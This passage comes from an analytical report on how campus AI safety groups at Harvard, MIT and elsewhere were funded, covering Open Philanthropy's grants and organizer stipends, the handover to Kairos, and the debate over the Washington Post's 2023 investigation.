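The awards in the table total about $3.97 million. Some of that money had little to do with the two clubs, such as the award for a summer fellowship for up to 15 researchers, which comes to about $23,300 each if CBAI filled every place. But the three largest awards, totaling $2.33 million, were for the groups' own programs, operating costs and office space. The awards of November and December 2023 total $1.16 million, almost the same as the single award for both groups in October 2024. That suggests the two groups together cost somewhat over $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy did not say how long the October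 2024 grant had to last, so any estimate of its cost per student would be a guess.

The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT do not have small budgets, though most campus AI safety groups may, as their defenders often say. By comparison, Stanford law school's EA group received $5,000 a year from the same foundation.

CBAI also has a narrower base of support than its three listed grantmakers suggest, because all three lead back to the same funder. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on tax filings, shows that they gave CBAI a total of $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024. The largest, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $2,399,420. That is exactly the sum of four awards in the table ($550,000, $612,470, $1,170,000 and $66,950), so the foundation was almost certainly passing on money that Open Philanthropy had recommended. The second is Open Philanthropy's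 own Action Fund, and the third is Good Ventures, whose $151,678 matches the Harvard lease.

By 2026, CBAI also had potential funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MAIA still names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as its funder.

### What the students learn

The technical fellowship at Harvard lasts eight weeks, and AISST expects participants to know the basics of machine learning. They study forecasts of AI progress, how companies train language models, how safety can fail in the process, and why a system might behave badly even after apparently correct training. They also study research into what happens inside neural networks, current plans for keeping systems safe once they match or exceed human abilities, and how well those plans work on today's systems. In past semesters AISST has had more than 100 applicants and accepted about half.

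In autumn 2022 the organizers watched how the first sections of each week responded to a reading. If those sections responded poorly, the organizers tried to replace it before the later sections met. Sometimes they gave different sections different readings to see which went better. They also found that many participants' favorite topic was interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. It came in weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left, so the organizers started looking for ways to move it earlier.

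The technical fellowship leaves out the implications for government and policy, which AISST covers in a separate Governance, Policy and Strategy Fellowship. Students can take both, but someone who takes only the technical course could spend eight weeks on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend without discussing which developers should have that power, or whether anyone should build such systems. When the Harvard and MIT organizers ran two governance groups in autumn 2022, 14 of the 15 people who started were still attending near the end of term, compared with fewer than half in the technical course. These numbers are small, and people who choose a policy seminar may be more committed.

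Members also do research. The Crimson described one project on new ways to detect when an AI system behaves abnormally and another that traced particular behaviors to the internal components that produce them. In January 2023 CBAI and the two groups planned a bootcamp for students who cared about AI safety but had little machine learning experience.

The groups have become more involved with faculty over time. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy made a grant for a conference that AISST members would run with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. That autumn Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, taught a course on AI safety for credit, and three of his students explained online why they had enrolled. One of them, Jay, who helps run AISST, hoped to get a more comprehensive view of the subject, including important dangers that Jay may have overlooked. Jay had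 also signed up partly to hear Barak's own opinions about AI safety, though Barak was not the kind of skeptical professor Mukobi had planned to avoid at Stanford.

### How much the teaching takes for granted

The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) says on its *Our Mission* page that it exists to "reduce catastrophic risks from AI through research, education, and capacity building". It says many experts expect AI to match humans in every domain within one or two decades. According to the group, criminals or terrorists could then use AI to design worse chemical or biological weapons, people could hand over so many decisions that they lose control of events, or a system with its own goals could try to defeat humanity. The page does not mention experts who expect such systems much later or think these dangers are unlikely.

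Much of the technical teaching would still be useful if all of that were wrong. Working out which parts of a neural network produce a certain behavior is useful computer science, and a student can learn to do it while thinking that talk of extinction is overblown. Students also examine whether proposed safety methods work on existing systems, and they may find that the methods don't.

The mission has more influence on which questions the course covers. Participants discuss how to keep superhuman systems safe and when to expect transformative effects from AI, which more or less assumes that those effects are coming. Someone worried mainly about surveillance or biased hiring software would assign some of the same papers but use the eight weeks quite differently.

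The choice of teachers probably matters at least as much as the choice of readings. AISST's own members lead the discussions, and membership was at first open only to people considering a career in alignment. A beginner with doubts will therefore usually be talking to a well-informed person who does not share them. That person can explain the case for concern well, but perhaps not the case against it.

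In autumn 2022 the organizers held a debate on research into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Some safety researchers think this work makes systems safer, while others think it mainly makes them more useful and so speeds up development. Students would have learned from the debate, but both sides agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Debating an informed skeptic of that premise would have tested the group's views more.

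### The student newspaper's two articles

The Crimson published a short news article about the Harvard team on March 22, 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. It was friendly and quoted three people, all from the group. Max Nadeau, the deputy director, said economic or military competition could lead to a race to the bottom, with organizations releasing dangerous systems early. Stephen Casper, an MIT graduate student, worried that technology can "put lots of power into the hands of very few people". Many critics of the AI safety movement would say the same. The article did not mention who funded the group.

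Eight days later, the magazine article by Scott and Wall-Feng discussed money at length. It focused mainly on Harvard's undergraduate EA group, which is separate from AISST but shared members with it. In 2022, part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for students to spend a weekend retreat at Essex Woods, which charged about $5,000 a night. The organizers evidently knew how this might look, since they asked on their feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel.

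Open Philanthropy had also recommended $8.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism to lease an EA office in Harvard Square for five years, with some meeting space for students. In an online discussion of possible names, Levin argued against including the words "effective altruism" because they would draw accusations of hypocrisy from people who hadn't thought about how nice offices affect productivity. The office never opened. Levin told the reporters that Open Philanthropy put the grant under review after the Centre signed the lease, and that the Centre was trying to sublet the space.

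In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant, $75,000, to Pollack for organizing the EA community at Harvard. By the time of the article she had stopped that work and, with the foundation's approval, had spent about $14,000 of the money on the safety team, including $7,200 on software and most of the rest on lodging for a workshop with the MIT group. Davies had wanted a club with its own identity and a broader appeal than EA, and he got one, but money granted for EA organizing paid some of its bills. Davies also received a stipend from Open Philanthropy. He told Scott and Wall-Feng that he thought of it as an hourly wage, because he had given up other jobs to build the group, and that he didn't know whether he was allowed to disclose the amount.

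The reporters found that what the EA group taught newcomers differed from what it mostly did. Its seven-week introductory course covered global health and animal welfare as well as AI. But one student who later joined the board said the group had at first been "only focused on longtermism and AI", with no major initiative in global health. Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president, replied that it tried not to favor any problem unfairly, though he guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else. An AI safety club avoids this difficulty because everyone who signs up knows the subject in advance.

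Most of the skeptics in the article had taken part in the EA programs. One sophomore said that joining a movement meant accepting all of its ideas, and that this led people to absurd conclusions. He had heard members discuss killing all wild animals to spare them suffering, and he knew someone who disliked computer science but kept studying it because they thought it was the most effective use of their time. A freshman questioned how the spending on space, food and parties was effective. He loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics because he felt he owed something to humanity.

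Some organizers explained the spending more readily than others. When the reporters asked Jurkovic how the group used its grants, he paused for 15 seconds and said that it sometimes got funding for club activities. Levin compared the spending to what companies spend on recruitment. He said AI safety was short of people rather than money, so "if we have money and not people, how do we convert between the two?" He then worried that he had made it sound as if the money came first and the reasons for spending it came later, and said he did not believe that. An organizer of the introductory course thought $1,000 would be a pretty good use of money if it could persuade five promising people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research.

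That is a fair argument if AI safety research is as valuable as she believed and if the money changes what people do. But it does little to answer the freshman's question about whether the dinners and offices did any good. Davies at least gave an example, describing people at the safety team's office working through problems together at whiteboards.

None of the students in the article objected to the safety team's own teaching. The board member who had found no global health work in the EA group stayed after someone there pointed out that anyone who took the initiative could get resources. That student went on to lead a study of lead exposure in poorer countries, and told the reporters that the group had money and access to experts, though they still did not fully share its values.

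## Paying student organizers, from Open Philanthropy to Kairos

The Harvard and MIT groups got most of their money through a nonprofit, but at many other universities Open Philanthropy made personal grants directly to organizers for their time and their clubs' expenses. These grants came through the University Organizer Fellowship, which the foundation launched in 2022 and closed in July 2025. In those three years it argued for paying student organizers well, then stopped paying undergraduates, and finally handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos.

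### Two fellowships in 2022

The University Organizer Fellowship was for anyone, student or not, who wanted to run or support a university group, whether for a few hours a week or full time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had previously paid organizers at selected universities. In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel said that under the new program, Open Philanthropy would consider any university in almost any country. It would fund EA groups as well as groups devoted to AI safety, existential risk, forecasting or rationality. Few of these other groups existed at the time, so the foundation also expected to learn something from funding them.

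The program offered little besides money. Bergal said it would not provide mentors or retreats, at least for now, and that the foundation would refer organizers elsewhere for those. She also listed useful jobs that nobody was clearly responsible for, including writing good materials for non-EA groups, giving new organizers in-person help at the start of the year, and finding people who could start new groups. Kairos now does most of these jobs or plans to.

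At first Open Philanthropy quoted pay as full-time salaries, prorated by hours worked. The range for American undergraduates was $45,000 to $80,000 a year, or roughly $22 to $38 an hour. Few students could have received close to the annual sums, because most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. A later version of Open Philanthropy's page lists $21 to $27 an hour for undergraduates and $25 to $32 for other part-time organizers, with the top of each range down by almost a third. At the later rates, an undergraduate working ten hours a week for a 15-week term would have received $3,150 to $4,050. Organizers generally received the money as a lump-sum grant, and they were not employees of the foundation. They could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, though introductory reading didn't count.

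Bergal wanted even willing volunteers to ask for money. A reader of the 2022 post pointed out that an 18- or 19-year-old who had just taken over a club might find it presumptuous to ask for pay, or even wrong to take it for altruistic work. Bergal answered that anyone organizing for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying. She thought people generally did better work when they were paid, and that the payments would show other students they could organize without making huge sacrifices. So the foundation knew it would sometimes pay for work it could have had for free.

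According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, the fellowship lasted two years, started at $100,000 a year and required full-time work, which generally ruled out undergraduates. Fellows in the United States also received $14,050 a year for health insurance, and every fellow got $10,000 a year for personal development. Those who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses, but fellows could instead do research on AI, start a company or set up a publishing house.

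Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* names eight people in the first cohort, one of whom received money from another program. The other seven shared $1,889,027 over two years, an average of about $135,000 a year each. At least three of them worked on recruiting people to the field. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former Stanford EA president, was working on university programs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olivia Jimenez, a recent Columbia graduate, had been doing outreach at technical universities, and Julia Karbing, who had run the EA group in Oxford, was starting an organization to build the AI safety movement. Others did research, including one who later led work at METR on which AI capabilities pose the greatest risks.

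Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for the Century Fellowship on September 14, 2023. It said shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, had turned out to make more sense in almost every case. The change would have had little effect on undergraduates with part-time stipends, which came from the other program.

### Choosing organizers

Bergal cared most about whether organizers were "truth-seeking and open-minded" and whether they understood their group's subject or at least knew what they didn't understand. They also needed enough social skill not to put people off, which she called a much lower bar than being outgoing. She added a fourth requirement, genuinely caring about the group, after a reader said the original list could describe friendly, hardworking philosophers who behaved no more ethically than anyone else. She also valued friendliness, conscientiousness and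 ambition but didn't require them.

She was wary of ambition on its own. She wrote that an energetic organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas could misrepresent them to many people and might do more damage than a lazy one. When a reader asked whether she would rather make existing organizers more ambitious or more truth-seeking, she chose truth-seeking and said it wasn't close. She relaxed these standards for people who mainly worked behind the scenes, for groups that already had strong organizers who wanted the person on board, and for places far from any EA hub, where a better candidate might not appear for years.

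By the time of the post, Open Philanthropy had directly evaluated 78 organizers and offered funding to 47, or 60 percent. That is a fairly generous rate for a program with high standards, but Bergal attributed it to most applicants having met them.

The four requirements do not include a belief that AI threatens humanity. But Zabel wrote that people who were emotionally committed to the foundation's goals tended to produce better results over the long run, and that she hoped to avoid funding organizers who only pretended to share those goals. A skeptic could have met Bergal's written criteria but would have had to explain why they wanted to run a club on AI risk. This matters for the charge that the money promoted one view of AI, because the foundation would not have needed to tell organizers what to teach if it had chosen people who largely agreed with it.

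### Why Zabel wanted to pay more

Zabel wanted to make organizing a "highly compelling career path". She started from the foundation's survey evidence that student groups had helped people into the field. The job was also hard, because organizers had to learn difficult subjects well enough to lead discussions with very bright people, mentor students not much younger than themselves and sort out personal disputes, often without a manager and while studying for a degree. People who could do this had other offers, and she had heard many stories of promising candidates put off by low pay.

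Zabel gave the example of raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour. If the raise made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling, she was "pretty confident" that it would be worth the money, leaving aside the other risks of funding. She said a middling group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

An organizer who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would cost an extra $6,750 a year. If each raise increases a group's chance of being very strong by 5 percentage points, the foundation would have to give 20 raises, at a total of $135,000, to expect one more very strong group. If a very strong group has ten strong members and a middling one has fewer than five, each additional strong member costs less than $27,000. Open Philanthropy's later grant for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's (CBAI's) summer research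 fellowship works out to a similar amount, $23,300 a place. If each group has three organizers working those hours, the cost per additional strong member rises to as much as $81,000.

The hours and group sizes here are illustrative, since Zabel gave neither. She wrote that the foundation's own cost-effectiveness estimates were hard to share because they were rough and contained sensitive judgments about the value of particular kinds of work.

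Her example assumes that better pay produces better groups, either by attracting stronger organizers or by getting more out of the same ones. The 5 points were hypothetical, and Zabel said the foundation wasn't sure the effect would be that large but thought the experiment was worth trying for a few years. Either way, most of the raise would go to people whose groups would have turned out the same without it.

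It also assumes that some groups do better than others because of their organizers. Zabel saw that success varied a lot between groups, even at top universities, and took this to suggest that moderate differences in organizers mattered greatly. But groups also differ in age, in how many researchers live nearby, and in whether several friends happen to join together. The Harvard team started with people who were already interested after a semester of existential-risk programming, and a new group elsewhere would not have had the same start however much its organizers were paid.

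Finally, the strong members have to do something valuable they would not have done otherwise. Zabel's foundation valued work on the long-term future very highly, so even a small chance of producing more of it could justify spending a lot. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could accept every other step and still object to paying $20 an hour, let alone $35.

### Risks the foundation saw in advance

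Zabel and Bergal named most of the objections to their program early on. Zabel expected generous pay to attract some people who did not share the foundation's goals. She didn't mind this in principle, because "we're funding work, not feelings". But the results of organizing were hard to measure and the foundation had little time to check, so it had to rely on the organizers' own commitment. Someone motivated by money might also leave abruptly for a better offer, or quietly use the group for another purpose.

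She also knew that the payments might look frivolous, but she said the foundation would rather explain an unusual decision than avoid a good one "out of fear of social censure". She thought this approach had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to the foundation's goals.

Zabel was less sure that the foundation could support organizers properly. It had assigned fewer staff to the work than CEA had, and she expected slow decisions and some serious early mistakes. She admitted she had no great response to this beyond confidence in her team and hope that other organizations would help.

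Bergal added that they might be misjudging organizers. They might be turning away people who would have done no harm, since newcomers put off by a weak organizer might have left later anyway. Or they might be accepting too many, driving off the most capable students and weakening the trust the community relied on.

These warnings were fair, and two of them came true in a sense. The foundation ended the undergraduate stipends because of worries about how the money looked, and its limited capacity to support organizers helped end the program.

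### The $6.8 million

Open Philanthropy recommended about $6,798,374 through the University Organizer Fellowship from 2022 to 2024. This total covers groups on effective altruism (EA), longtermism, rationality and other causes as well as AI safety. Open Philanthropy later said that nearly all the money outside EA groups went to AI safety groups, but it did not give the split between the two. The AI safety groups' share is therefore less than $6.8 million, possibly much less.

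The money also went well beyond elite American universities. The list of places has about 135 entries, a few of which repeat a university under a slightly different name. It includes Stanford, Yale and Princeton, but also Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the University of Nigeria and several city groups. Divided evenly among 120 places, the total would come to about $57,000 each for the whole period, though the real distribution was surely uneven.

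Harvard and MIT are also on the list, although their main support came separately through CBAI. The three largest awards to CBAI for those two groups equaled about a third of the fellowship's total spending. Harvard's budget was much larger than most clubs' budgets, and the average doesn't reflect how much the foundation spent on its favored campuses.

### No more pay for undergraduates

In late 2024 Open Philanthropy announced two changes for applications received after December 31. EA groups would have to apply to CEA, which had run the earlier program, and undergraduates would no longer get stipends for organizing any kind of group. Existing grants would continue, mostly to the end of the academic year. AI safety groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy for expenses such as food, retreats and sometimes offices.

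The transfer of EA groups was mostly administrative. Small grants to student groups take a lot of staff time, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was already mentoring the organizers and holding retreats for them. CEA expected to make more grants for group expenses and had already taken over paying two full-time organizers. It did not start paying part-time organizers, but said it might later.

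Open Philanthropy found the decision on stipends harder. Organizers it surveyed said the money had made them more motivated and effective and had let them work more hours, and some said they could not have organized without it. The foundation described the effect as "not enormous" but "substantive". But organizers also often reported that other students took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some were reluctant to mention them. The foundation also noted that part-time pay for undergraduates was fairly unusual among university groups in other fields.

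It described its reasoning as "spending weirdness points wisely", meaning that people tolerate only so much oddness from a group, so the group should save it for what matters. A student who has to defend an unusual claim about AI is better off not having to defend a paycheck as well. The surveys give some support to Zabel's assumption that pay improves an organizer's work, but they rely on organizers' own accounts. They could not show whether higher pay had attracted better organizers or made any group very strong.

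The decision is hard to reconcile with what Zabel wrote in 2022 about social censure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint in a comment on the announcement. He argued that if stipends were a cost-effective way to do good, then dropping them to look frugal wasted money, and that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness would now have to explain why its funder had compromised on it. Other readers replied that harm to reputation should count against the stipends. An organizer's main job is to attract people, so a payment that puts people off is less effective, however hard the organizer works. The replies are stronger than Habryka allowed, because the foundation had never shown that stipends were worth the money.

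Banerjee, a former Columbia organizer, had gone further in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, writing that paying organizers might be harmful.

Some students objected instead that they needed the money. One who ran an EA group alone told CEA in a reply that a part-time grant had been the most important thing in getting the group started, and feared that only well-off students could now lead one. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56 percent of full-time undergraduates in the UK had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week, about the same hours as the larger organizing grants covered. A reader of Open Philanthropy's announcement proposed keeping stipends for students with financial need, at ordinary campus wages. The foundation did not adopt this proposal, which would have answered much of the criticism from both sides.

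Open Philanthropy made an exception for graduate students. On January 21, 2025, it amended the announcement to say it would keep paying them to organize non-EA groups, and called the omission an oversight. Universities pay graduate students for many kinds of work, so a stipend looks less odd, and the foundation thought their time was worth more on average. The replacement page kept their rate at $25 to $32 an hour.

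### Kairos takes over

Kairos began in mid-2024 by advising organizers. Kairos' *Fieldbuilder Support Program* paired them with someone who had already run an AI safety group, for at least three weeks of help planning the semester. It supported organizers at over 35 universities. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates the grant to October 2024.

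*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced on July 22, 2025, that Kairos would also take over the funding. Open Philanthropy closed its program the same day. It said it had wanted to hand off its small grants for some time but had lacked a clear candidate to take over those for AI safety groups. It also thought that organizers needed more active support than it had given them, which was the weakness Zabel had identified three years earlier.

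The new program, Pathfinder, combined the mentoring with the funding. Covarrubias and Topaz said each group would initially get $500. Its organizers would then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos would use the budget to decide on longer-term funding. Covarrubias and Topaz expected groups to receive about as much as before. Experienced organizers who didn't want a mentor could apply for funding alone.

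The way students received the money changed more than the amount. Open Philanthropy had paid grants into organizers' personal bank accounts, which could complicate their taxes and made the spending hard to track. Under Pathfinder, a group without a legal entity gets a card with a spending limit, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative holds the funds as fiscal sponsor. An organizer can still buy pizza for a reading group without waiting for a reimbursement, but never holds the club's whole budget personally. This addresses part of Zabel's worry that organizers might use a group for their own ends.

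To qualify, an organizer must help lead an AI safety group or plan to found one. According to Topaz, applicants also need a strong interest in the subject and enough knowledge to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Groups may focus on policy, security or the welfare of AI systems as well as technical safety. The application takes about an hour, including recorded answers to two short questions, and Kairos makes most decisions without a call, according to its *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026).

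Kairos says many of its mentors have worked at organizations such as METR, RAND and Redwood Research, and that they can help organizers with their own careers. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists stipends for graduate students only. An undergraduate who runs a club gets no pay but has regular calls with someone who knows the field's employers, which may be worth more to an ambitious student than $25 an hour.

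### Looking for founders

Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, according to Kairos (2026). But it could help only organizers who came forward, and in 2026 Kairos began funding an effort to find those who hadn't come forward.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. It estimated that even among the top 30, some 200,000 students attended a university without one. Its two leaders, who had founded groups at their own universities, believe that many campuses have a student who could start a group but has never considered it, doesn't know that help exists, or is put off by the work. They look for these students through referrals, encourage them to start a group, advise them, and may supply outside organizers to do some of the early work.

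They have named 36 priority schools, including Duke, Johns Hopkins, Howard, Spelman and a number of small liberal arts colleges. Open Philanthropy also lists nine of the 36 among the places where it supported groups between 2022 and 2024. Some of those were probably EA groups, but one of the nine schools, the University of Southern California, had an AI safety group in 2022. Clubs evidently lapse when their organizers leave, even if they have received a grant.

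The initiative asks people to "have a low bar" when they suggest a possible founder. This is in slight tension with Bergal's fear of organizers who misrepresent the ideas, although Pathfinder still selects whom it supports. Davies and Mukobi started their clubs because they wanted to. A student whom the initiative approaches may become just as keen, but will first have been prompted by an organization that had already picked the campus.

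### The $50 million grant

In the second half of 2026, Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is about 56 times the 2024 grant. No Coefficient Giving page about the award has been found, so the amount and purpose given here are as Kairos reported them.

Student groups will get only part of Kairos's funding. The money also covers SPAR, a research training program that received 6,000 applications in its latest round; a residency for people who want to work in AI safety outside research; the Global Challenges Project's workshops; a new incubator for nonprofits; and a team for short-term projects. Kairos has not said how it will divide the total, so comparing $25 million a year with the old fellowship's $6.8 million would exaggerate the growth in campus funding.

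For student groups, Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who each serve several campuses, let organizers stay with other groups to learn from them, and support more student-run events. A junior post on its groups team pays $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two years after undergraduates lost their stipends, salaries like these have made community-building an attractive career for professional staff, as Zabel had hoped.

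Kairos says it is investing more in university groups partly because the most promising people in its programs now start useful work within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency, and its examples include people dropping out of university. Kairos presents the change as good news, and it may be good for the field, but a student who leaves without a degree bears most of the risk if the job or the forecast doesn't work out.

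Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a database through which organizations can share information about program participants and job applicants. It describes the database as "consent-first" and says people will be able to see their profiles, add to them or opt out. Good candidates could end up filling out far fewer applications, but one program's poor opinion of a student could also reach a large share of the field's employers.

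Kairos thanked Bergal for pushing it to be ambitious and said that she and her team had substantially shaped its strategy. In 2022 she had wanted organizations that supported student groups to prove themselves on a small scale first, and Kairos had done roughly that. But because she and her team helped shape the strategy, campus funding did not become independent of Open Philanthropy when Kairos took over the grants.

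Readers on LessWrong mostly welcomed the announcement, with some reservations. One warned that Kairos might grow too fast and not know how to direct the larger organization. Its staff had grown from three in January 2026 to 12, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year. Another reader thought Kairos was taking on too many new projects and overestimating how easily it could tell whether each had worked.

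In a third objection, the reader asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An AI safety group organizer who does not work for Kairos replied that Kairos screened carefully for people who cared about the outcome and encouraged them to ask whether they should work at the companies at all. The organizer also made Mukobi's argument that training equal numbers for both sides still does good because safety is the more neglected field.

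The reader then asked the organizer to imagine that AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who build more capable systems. Builders are easy to hire because the salaries are high, so the companies would be short of safety researchers, and each new one would let them employ nine more builders. The organizer's argument therefore depends on safety research mainly reducing the danger rather than mainly removing an obstacle to going faster. The reader wanted Kairos to have a serious program for encouraging people to leave jobs where they think they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing so.

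## The Washington Post investigation of 2023 and the replies to it

Most of the readers who questioned Kairos's plans already thought AI was dangerous. In a July 2023 article for The Washington Post, Nitasha Tiku examined how students at elite universities had come to worry about killer AI, and she attributed much of it to money. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) gives the headline as "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The Anchorage Daily News also ran the article.

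Tiku began with Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction. He had expected his students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and weapons that choose their own targets, but he found that some cared more about the risk that AI could become as smart as people and destroy them, which Tiku called "purely hypothetical".

Tiku traced the growth of concern about existential risk from AI to donors. Open Philanthropy began to prioritize the subject in 2016, when, according to its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky, it offered little status or money. According to Tiku, the foundation then set out to develop a supply of young people who would join top companies and push for change from inside. Universities offered prestige and idealistic recruits. She added that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. The connection is relevant, although one reader pointed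 out online that Karnofsky wrote the post she cited before Anthropic existed.

Readers sympathetic to effective altruism (EA) disagreed about how hostile the article was. One called its tone "pretty supportive", while another listed loaded phrases such as "dorm-room musings". Open Philanthropy thanked Tiku for letting it comment on several points before publication. In its public reply, it objected more to the impression her figures gave than to the figures themselves.

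### The money

The largest figure Tiku reported was the "nearly half a billion dollars" that Open Philanthropy had spent on developing talent to fight rogue AI. The foundation agreed that it had spent that much on AI in total over eight years, if one counts its work on EA and existential risk as partly about AI. But it said that less than 5 percent had gone to student-oriented activities such as groups and courses.

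The foundation could have spent at most $25 million on students, which is five percent of $500 million. That averages about $3 million a year, though spending was probably well above average in the later years because the main campus programs began in 2020 or later. The $6.8 million for organizers in 2022 to 2024 is well below the $25 million maximum.

Open Philanthropy also gave an example of a typical club's budget, supplied by one American organizer. The club spent about $2,800 on food at events, $1,500 on books and other reading material, $200 on digital services such as Zoom and $3,000 on its annual retreat, for a total of $7,500. At that rate, $25 million would fund 20 clubs for more than 160 years. Either the foundation spent far less than 5 percent on students, or most of the money went to things not in the sample budget.

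Those things include pay and offices. At the foundation's 2022 rates, an organizer who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have received roughly $6,600 to $11,400, so paying even one person could more than double the cost of the sample club. The $250,000 for the Harvard team's office would have covered 33 such clubs for a year.

Open Philanthropy chose the sample and did not publish the other budgets. Its claim that nearly all groups spent much less than $100,000 a year is plausible, but it is little evidence of where most of the money went. In November and December 2023, less than six months after the reply, the foundation awarded $1.16 million for the Harvard and MIT groups, as much as 155 of the sample clubs would spend in a year.

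The reply is more convincing on pay. Tiku wrote that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year". On top of that, she reported, their groups could get up to $100,000 for expenses, and the leaders themselves got $14,500 toward health insurance. Open Philanthropy replied that the $80,000 was prorated, so only a student taking a gap year to organize full time in an expensive city might get it, and that most grants were far smaller. The words "as much as" made Tiku's sentence accurate, but many readers would have thought students could earn that much for running a club between classes. Someone working ten hours a week during the school year would have earned at most about a seventh of the $80,000.

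Tiku may also have combined the terms of two programs, since her figures for insurance and group expenses nearly match those of Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, which generally excluded undergraduates. But the foundation did not raise this in its reply, so its program for student organizers may have offered similar terms at the time.

The reply corrects a misleading impression of ordinary clubs. It does much less to correct the impression of clubs at elite universities, which the headline was about, because the Harvard and MIT clubs did have large budgets.

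### Present harms and students' time

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and other AI ethicists argued that the safety movement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing and drowned out calls for remedies. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told Tiku. The harms they cited included racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without paying them.

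Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that they shared a root problem with the theoretical harms, because in both cases AI systems did not behave as their programmers intended. In its longer reply, the foundation compared AI to climate change. It argued that people who worry about a catastrophic rise in sea level do not distract anyone from today's bad weather, and that some safeguards might work against both small and extreme AI failures.

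Levine's explanation fits some of the harms. Ahmed, whose research on the movement informed Tiku's reporting, gives the example of hiring software that learns from the résumés of mostly white male Ivy League graduates and then gives everyone else lower scores. Its developers probably did not intend that. But when a company trains a model on artists' work without paying them, it has made a business decision, and the model has not malfunctioned. Face recognition that helps a government track its critics may be working as the buyer intended. Making such systems follow instructions more reliably would not help the people they harm.

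Even if every harm had the same cause, the reply would not settle the complaint about students. A student who spends eight weeks of evenings reading about superhuman systems cannot spend those evenings studying mortgage algorithms, and a first job in one field likewise rules out a first job in the other. In the climate comparison, a scientist who studies ice sheets and an engineer who designs a town's flood defenses may be on the same side, but they do different work. Open Philanthropy showed that the two concerns are compatible, but not that students were dividing their time between them sensibly.

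The critics' complaint about careers also relies on an unproven assumption that students who took up AI safety would otherwise have worked on present harms. Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford organizer, thought the strongest of them were heading for finance, technology and consulting. If he was right, drawing a student away from a trading firm did not take anyone away from the study of bias. Edwards also seems to have met students who were preoccupied with rogue AI before Stanford had an AI safety group, though the campus already had an EA group that may have influenced them.

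Gebru's charge is therefore stronger as a claim about money and public debate than as a claim about any one student. Ahmed makes the argument about money in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She says, without giving figures, that far more funding goes to the view that artificial general intelligence is essential to solving social problems than to work on everyday harms. She also does not accept that people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety are natural opponents, though most accounts of the dispute present them that way.

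### Forums, experts and what students are told

Edwards was a critic whose own program Open Philanthropy had helped fund. He told Tiku that the movement's online forums worked a little like peer review, because authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the writing was, but said the process lacked the precision that comes from putting ideas before experts. He described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

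Forum users can quickly catch an error in an argument, but they are less likely to question an assumption that nearly all of them share. Students who came to the subject through a reading group might not know that experts elsewhere disputed that assumption. But Edwards's own forecast had been reviewed no more than a forum post. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said it was "not happening" because too many humans were in the loop, and would be for 20 or 30 years.

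Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, told Tiku that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. She and four colleagues were studying how this worked. They posted a first version of their paper in November 2023, and the journal First Monday published the finished one in April 2024. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat et al., 2024) argues that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

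Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary student whose path, they say, approximates a real one. The student, a computer science undergraduate concerned about ethics, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. After taking a job building language models, the student reads safety research on the forums in the evenings, then realizes that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think.

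They then examine four ways in which the community spreads and sustains its ideas:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

The list does not include campus groups. The paper is better evidence about the world a student might enter than about how a club affects its members, and readers cannot tell from the opening story how many students follow that route.

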